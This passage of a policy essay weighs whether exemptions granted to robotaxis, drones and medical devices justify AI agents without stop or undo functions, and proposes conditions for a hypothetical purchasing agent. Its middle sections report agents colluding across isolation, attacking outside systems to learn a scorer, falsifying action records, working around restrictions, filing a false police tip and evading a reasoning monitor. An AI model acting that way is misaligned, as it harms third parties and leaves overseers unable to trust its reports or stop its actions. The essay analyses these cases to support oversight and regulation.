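| Cruz's SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Waivers or changes to federal regulations | Two years, renewable to a total of ten | Harmful incidents within 72 hours |
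| Texas sandbox | Testing without some state licences and approvals | 36 months, and extendable | Every quarter |

Article 14 still applies in the European sandbox. A company that follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act, but it remains liable for any damage to others. The authority can suspend testing if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. For real-world tests outside a sandbox, the Act also requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Act is therefore more explicit about undoing decisions in these tests than in ordinary use.

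The SANDBOX Act, which Cruz introduced in September 2025, is closer to a true waiver. A company would ask the White House science office to waive a rule, and the office would pass the request to the agency responsible for that rule. If the agency did not answer within 90 days, the office could presume that it had no objection, so a busy agency might lose its chance to object to waiving a safety rule. The office could also overturn a refusal on appeal.

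Cruz's bill applies to regulations, not to laws passed by Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act would work largely through DHS rules, so if both bills became law, a company might ask to have those rules waived. That act has no procedure for exempting a named company, but DHS would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year and could use a revision to release a whole class of them from the duty.

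Texas requires companies in its sandbox programme to report on their system's performance, how they are reducing its risks, and feedback from users. The state's attorney general cannot punish them for breaking a rule the programme has waived, but the programme cannot waive the AI law's core prohibitions, such as its ban on systems designed to encourage self-harm. That law does not require AI agents to have a stop function, so a company does not need a waiver from it to run an agent without one.

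### Agents that need no exemption

Most American companies are in the same position as that Texas company. No general federal law requires a purchasing agent, a coding agent or a customer service agent to have a stop button or a way to undo its actions. A company can leave both out, just as a carmaker can leave out the accelerator pedal. No regulator has to approve the decision, so none can require a staffed control room or monthly incident reports as a condition of approval. The same is largely true in the EU for agents outside the high-risk categories.

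Ordinary commercial law often holds a company to its agent's mistakes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The Act also lets an individual cancel a mistake made while dealing with someone else's automated system, if that system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. This protects a customer who types 40 instead of 4 into a shop's ordering system, but not a company whose own agent makes the same error. In the EU, consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days for any reason, but business buyers have no such right.

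Some companies are trying to get a stop function by contract. TechTarget reports that they are asking AI vendors for capabilities similar to a kill switch. A contract could be stricter than any of the bills in Congress, for example by setting a maximum halt time and requiring the vendor to prove every few months that it can restore deleted data. But normally only the parties can enforce a contract. The supplier whose confidential prices went to a rival would have no say in how quickly the agent could be stopped.

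## Does the precedent carry over to AI agents without a stop or undo function?

Regulators did not require robotaxis, drones or defibrillators to undo their actions, since nobody can reverse a collision or a shock. But nearly all of them kept some way to stop the machine. There is therefore plenty of precedent for allowing an AI agent without an undo function, but very little for allowing one without a stop function.

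### Three readings of the precedent

The exemptions can be read as support for conditional permission, which lets a system run under limits that loosen as evidence comes in. London and Danks proposed this for autonomous vehicles in *Regulating Autonomous Systems*, using the regulation of new drugs as their model. They argue that drugs and vehicles both meet changing conditions, and that in both cases people don't know many of the causes at work. Their proposal covers only vehicles, but the same reasons apply at least as well to AI agents.

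A law article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) tests five liability doctrines, including negligence and products liability, against different kinds of AI agent deployment. It finds that all five fail when nobody can identify the agent's developer or deployer, and it builds an alternative from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. An exemption would also be hard to apply to an agent that can't be traced to anyone, because an exemption needs a named holder who can lose it.

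The think tank interface takes a different lesson from driverless cars. Under the UK's 2024 Act, the person in the car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself. Interface wants responsibility for AI agents to shift to developers in a similar way as users lose control. An injured person would then have someone to sue, but there would still be no way to stop the agent.

The opposing reading is that regulators kept a stop, so the precedent counts against agents that lack one. On this reading, Zoox's case does not support an agent that nobody can interrupt, because Zoox needed an attentive remote assistant who could stop every car. The law article partly supports this view. One of its objections to making agents legal persons is that personhood alone would not supply "a mechanism for cessation". The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act also want a stop function, though they were responding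 to an AI incident, not to the history of robotaxis. The main counterexample is European drone law, which permits flights in which the pilot cannot intervene, once an authority has reviewed the risk.

Another possibility is that the precedent does not transfer at all, because agents differ too much from cars and pumps. This view is hard to attribute to a specific source, but *Law-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, comes fairly close by comparing agents to people instead of machines. It proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents, covering about as many laws as people must obey, because current models can already read and reason about legal texts. Under this approach, a purchasing agent should be governed more like an employee than a robotaxi.

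### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, despite recognising that this was outside their assignment.

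The agents set up their main message board on the evening of July 8, and the attack began on July 11. Anyone who had noticed the board would have had more than two days to shut it down.

In September, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models acted recklessly and were biased towards interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

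One of the four cases happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

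These were all hacking exercises with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks its September cases are unlikely to recur in ordinary use. These exercises are weak evidence of how often a purchasing agent would misbehave. The milder incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are closer to everyday work. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

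### The false police tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the page's form, suggesting it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that Claude left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

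CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. That was 81 days after the event, which happened on Saturday, July 18. Zoox had one business day to report a crash or an injury to NHTSA. The same deadline would have given Anthropic until Monday, July 20.

The Zoox rule is somewhat weaker than the comparison suggests, because NHTSA let the company count its one day from either the event or the moment it received notice of the event. A robotaxi company usually learns of a crash quickly, because the car has sensors and somebody may be hurt. A false form on a stranger's website produces no such signal. Under the same rule, Anthropic could have argued that its one day began only when it found the transcript. A reporting deadline for agents would therefore do little unless the company also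 had a duty to look for incidents.

### Six points of comparison

The strength of the analogy depends on how agents compare with the earlier systems in six respects:

| | Cars, drones and medical devices | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Operating area | Set roads, a flight area or one drug | Every account and network the agent can reach |
| Safe state | Park, land or give a preset dose | Usually a pause, except partway through a transaction |
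| Human baseline | Crashes per mile, or usual medical care | Available only for narrow tasks |
| Reversibility | Often impossible | Varies from one action to the next |
| Shared failures | Copies can make the same mistake | Copies can also coordinate |
| Working around restrictions | Not a known problem | Happened repeatedly in 2026 |

An agent's operator can limit which websites, accounts and payment methods it uses, much as NHTSA limited Zoox's roads and speeds. The 2026 incidents show how easily such limits can fail in practice. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases specified which systems were in scope, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When researchers re-ran parts of that test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so clearer instructions can help. They helped much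 less with Mythos 5, which stopped only after it saw unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

A boundary is more reliable if the agent cannot cross it, whatever the agent concludes. Anthropic believes its September incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It has since cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

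Cars have a version of this problem too. The demonstration permission barred Zoox from operating in heavy smoke, but the car that entered a fire scene in June 2026 drove through heavy smoke to reach it. Quartz (2026) reported that the car could not detect the smoke. The permission allowed brief departures in sudden emergencies, so this may not have been a breach, but the limit did not help the firefighters.

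A robotaxi that cannot continue is supposed to find somewhere to park. The equivalent for an agent is to give up on the task and tell somebody. Agents often did the opposite in 2026. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for cases where Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one of the September cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that case in depth, but the case suggests that an agent needs a way to end its own task as well as a person who can end it.

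### What would a regulator compare an agent with?

Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers because police forces have counted crashes for decades. Nobody keeps comparable figures on how often purchasing clerks order the wrong quantity or email a price list to the wrong firm. A company could compare error rates for one job by having staff and the agent process the same 1,000 requests. The comparison would be much harder to make for an agent that handles dozens of kinds of office work.

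Testing also predicts the behaviour of AI agents less reliably than that of brakes. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and the company describes representative testing as an open research problem. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in real ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during emissions tests, but its engineers had to program that deliberately, and investigators could find the code.

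The lack of an undo function is less of an obstacle. Regulators have accepted irreversible harm when it was rare enough or when the benefit outweighed it, but they have usually asked who bears the risk. In the worst of Anthropic's cases, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from the company it attacked and deleted records. A backup might restore the deleted records, but nobody can recall the copied data. Unlike someone who wears an insulin pump, these companies got no benefit in return for the risk.

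### Copies that fail together

After one Zoox car entered the fire scene, the company had to replace the software on all 105 cars. Copies of an AI model also share defects, and a company can run far more copies than that.

The OpenAI agents went further by organising. METR found that one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group.

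The rule of three, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a trial with no failures, is valid only if each attempt is independent. Independence is doubtful for robotaxis in a blackout, and more doubtful for agents that can recruit one another. However, only a small share of OpenAI's agents used the board, and each of Anthropic's September cases involved an agent working alone. Shared software also makes some remedies easier, since one halt or update can reach every copy a company runs.

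### Agents that work around their limits

The most serious difference between AI agents and the earlier systems is that agents have looked for ways around their restrictions to do what a user asked. No robotaxi is known to have looked for a way out of its permitted area because a passenger wanted to go further.

Nearly every condition of an exemption depends on accurate records. People left the dragging of a pedestrian out of Cruise's first crash reports, whereas some of OpenAI's agents falsified the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool a scorer check that OpenAI had apparently never implemented.

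Claude did not try to conceal anything in the September cases, but it could still mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. One that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated.

An exemption for an agent therefore cannot rely on the agent's account. The company must keep logs where the agent cannot change them, and the halt must work without the agent's cooperation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one suitable arrangement. If a classifier detects that a model is aggressively trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

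Given these six points, it is hard to argue that the precedent does not carry over at all. An agent with a narrow job, few permissions and a measurable human baseline resembles an insulin pump in most of the ways that matter. The objection to applying the precedent is much stronger for a general agent with open internet access.

The case for keeping a stop function looks stronger for AI agents than for cars. The best reason to leave a human out of a robotaxi is that danger can develop in two seconds, but the shortest run in Anthropic's September cases lasted about 10 hours. It therefore seems reasonable to permit, with conditions, some agents that have a stop function but no undo. For an agent with neither, the closest precedent is the European autonomous drone, which still has to land when its battery runs low.

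### Which conditions carry over?

Many of Zoox's conditions have an obvious equivalent, but three do not:

| Condition for Zoox | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| 50 cars at first, later 2,500 a year | A limit on spending, orders or customers |
| Permission that expires after one or two years | The same |
| Monthly event records, with the time, place and software version | A log of actions, with the time, account and model version |
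| Operating limits that NHTSA can expand | More suppliers or larger sums as evidence accumulates |
| Suspension or revocation | Withdrawal of the permission and the agent's credentials |
| Safety at least equal to a compliant car's | No compliant agent to compare with |
| Reports of crashes | No agreed definition of an incident |
| Monthly mileage for each numbered car | No agreed way to count agents |

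NHTSA could apply an equal-safety test because federal standards define a compliant car. A regulator of agents could instead compare the same agent with and without rollback to measure how much extra harm the missing function causes. NHTSA made this kind of comparison for Nuro's delivery pods. The test would share the Nuro comparison's flaw, since a badly behaved agent could pass if the version with rollback behaved just as badly.

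Defining an incident is difficult because damage is a poor test. NHTSA made Zoox report any contact reasonably associated with a risk of damage or injury, a definition that excluded contact from passengers getting in and out. A similar definition for agents might leave out the false police tip, which injured nobody and destroyed nothing. A definition that covered every unintended result would include trivial errors, such as a box of the wrong pens. Counting any action outside the agent's written permissions, whether or not it did harm, would be more practical because an exemption would already have to list those permissions.

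Counting agents is harder than counting cars. A company can start 2,500 copies of an agent in minutes, and some agents can start others, so a cap on the number of copies may have little effect. Limits on how much money the agents spend in total or how many records they change are easier to check.

Inspection is another gap. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI as guests. OpenAI defined the period they could study and could redact non-public information, though METR stated that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without the report noting it. NHTSA, by contrast, could inspect Zoox's cars and obtain video of reported events on request. An exemption for AI agents could give their regulator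 the same right.

### An illustration: a purchasing agent without rollback

The exemption below is invented. Suppose a law required every purchasing agent to have both an interrupt and a rollback. A manufacturer wants an agent to buy its office supplies and asks for relief from the rollback duty only, because its suppliers do not accept automatic reversals. A regulator might agree on these terms:

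| Term | Illustrative condition |
|---|---|
| Value | $2,000 an order and $20,000 a day, across all copies of the agent |
| Scope | 40 approved suppliers, card payments only, and no free-form messages or attachments |
| Delay | Every order waits 30 minutes before it goes out |
| Halt | A named employee or deputy, always on duty while the agent runs, can stop every copy within one minute |
| Lost connection | The agent places no orders while the halt system is unreachable |
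| First stage | An employee approves each of the first 500 orders |
| Daily check | Someone outside the purchasing team compares the logs with suppliers' records |
| Reports | One business day for an action outside the scope, five for a wrong order above $500, and monthly totals |
| Losses | The company pays suppliers' costs when the agent makes a mistake |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or sooner if the company replaces the model |
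| Revocation | Altered logs, a failed halt test, a missed report or a repeated action outside the scope |

These terms mostly control what the agent has the power to do. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, told PBS after the summer's incidents that safety increasingly depends on what authority agents have and which actions require approval.

The daily limit also lets the regulator calculate the most the company can lose from bad orders. If the agent starts buying the wrong things and someone notices within a day, the company can lose at most $20,000. If nobody notices for 81 days, the time it took for word of the false tip to reach the Philadelphia police, it can lose $1.62 million. The daily check is therefore as important as the cap. Because the check should alert the company almost immediately, the reporting period can start when the agent acts.

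The $2,000 limit on each order makes up for the short trial. Even if the first 500 orders were all correct, the true rate of bad orders could be as high as 0.6 percent, but the limit would keep the average loss to at most $12 an order. The company might accept that loss in return for the staff time it saves, and the suppliers would not have to bear it.

The named employee is probably the weakest part of the arrangement. Someone who waits months for a fault will stop watching closely, as the research on automation predicts. The regulator could deal with this by planting a suspicious order every few weeks, without warning, and timing the employee's response. The employee also needs separate access to the suppliers' accounts to cancel bad orders.

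These terms suit an agent that buys office chairs, which a supplier will usually take back, but not one that sends bank transfers or deletes customer records, where a single permitted action could do lasting damage. The regulator would have good reason to refuse such an agent the exemption or require a person to approve each irreversible step.

### Would this burden harmless agents?

Most purchasing agents will probably never make a worse mistake than ordering too much paper. A small florist that uses one to buy ribbon could not afford a daily audit and a deputy on call. Large companies could afford these more easily, so the rules might protect them from competition.

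Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, has made this argument about robotaxis. He favours very light regulation, partly because the builders had not worked out how to test their safety goals, and regulators would take at least a decade longer. He also wants hobbyists and small companies to stay free to experiment, even when the technology is dangerous. His concern for them is more pressing for agents, because one person can build an agent in an afternoon but not a robotaxi.

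The best reply is that the burden should depend on what an agent can do. European drone law already works this way. The simplest flights need no permission, some need only a declaration, and riskier ones need a full review. An agent that can only draft an order for someone to approve would need no exemption, while one that spends up to $200 a day with a few known suppliers might need only a declaration. The software vendor could also hold the exemption and run the halt system for thousands of small customers, so the florist would not need extra staff.

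Regulators would have to classify agents by what they can access rather than by their intended purpose. The agent that sent the false tip had the harmless-sounding task of generating example tasks on webpages, but it could submit a form to the police.

Sorting agents by access would still leave a difficult case, because many useful agents can send email and nobody can reliably unsend a message. If sending email alone required a full review, the florist's agent would need one. A sensible compromise might be to exempt agents that write only to contacts their owner has approved, with a delay before each message goes out. This would not prevent every leak, but it would let small businesses use simple agents without asking a regulator first.
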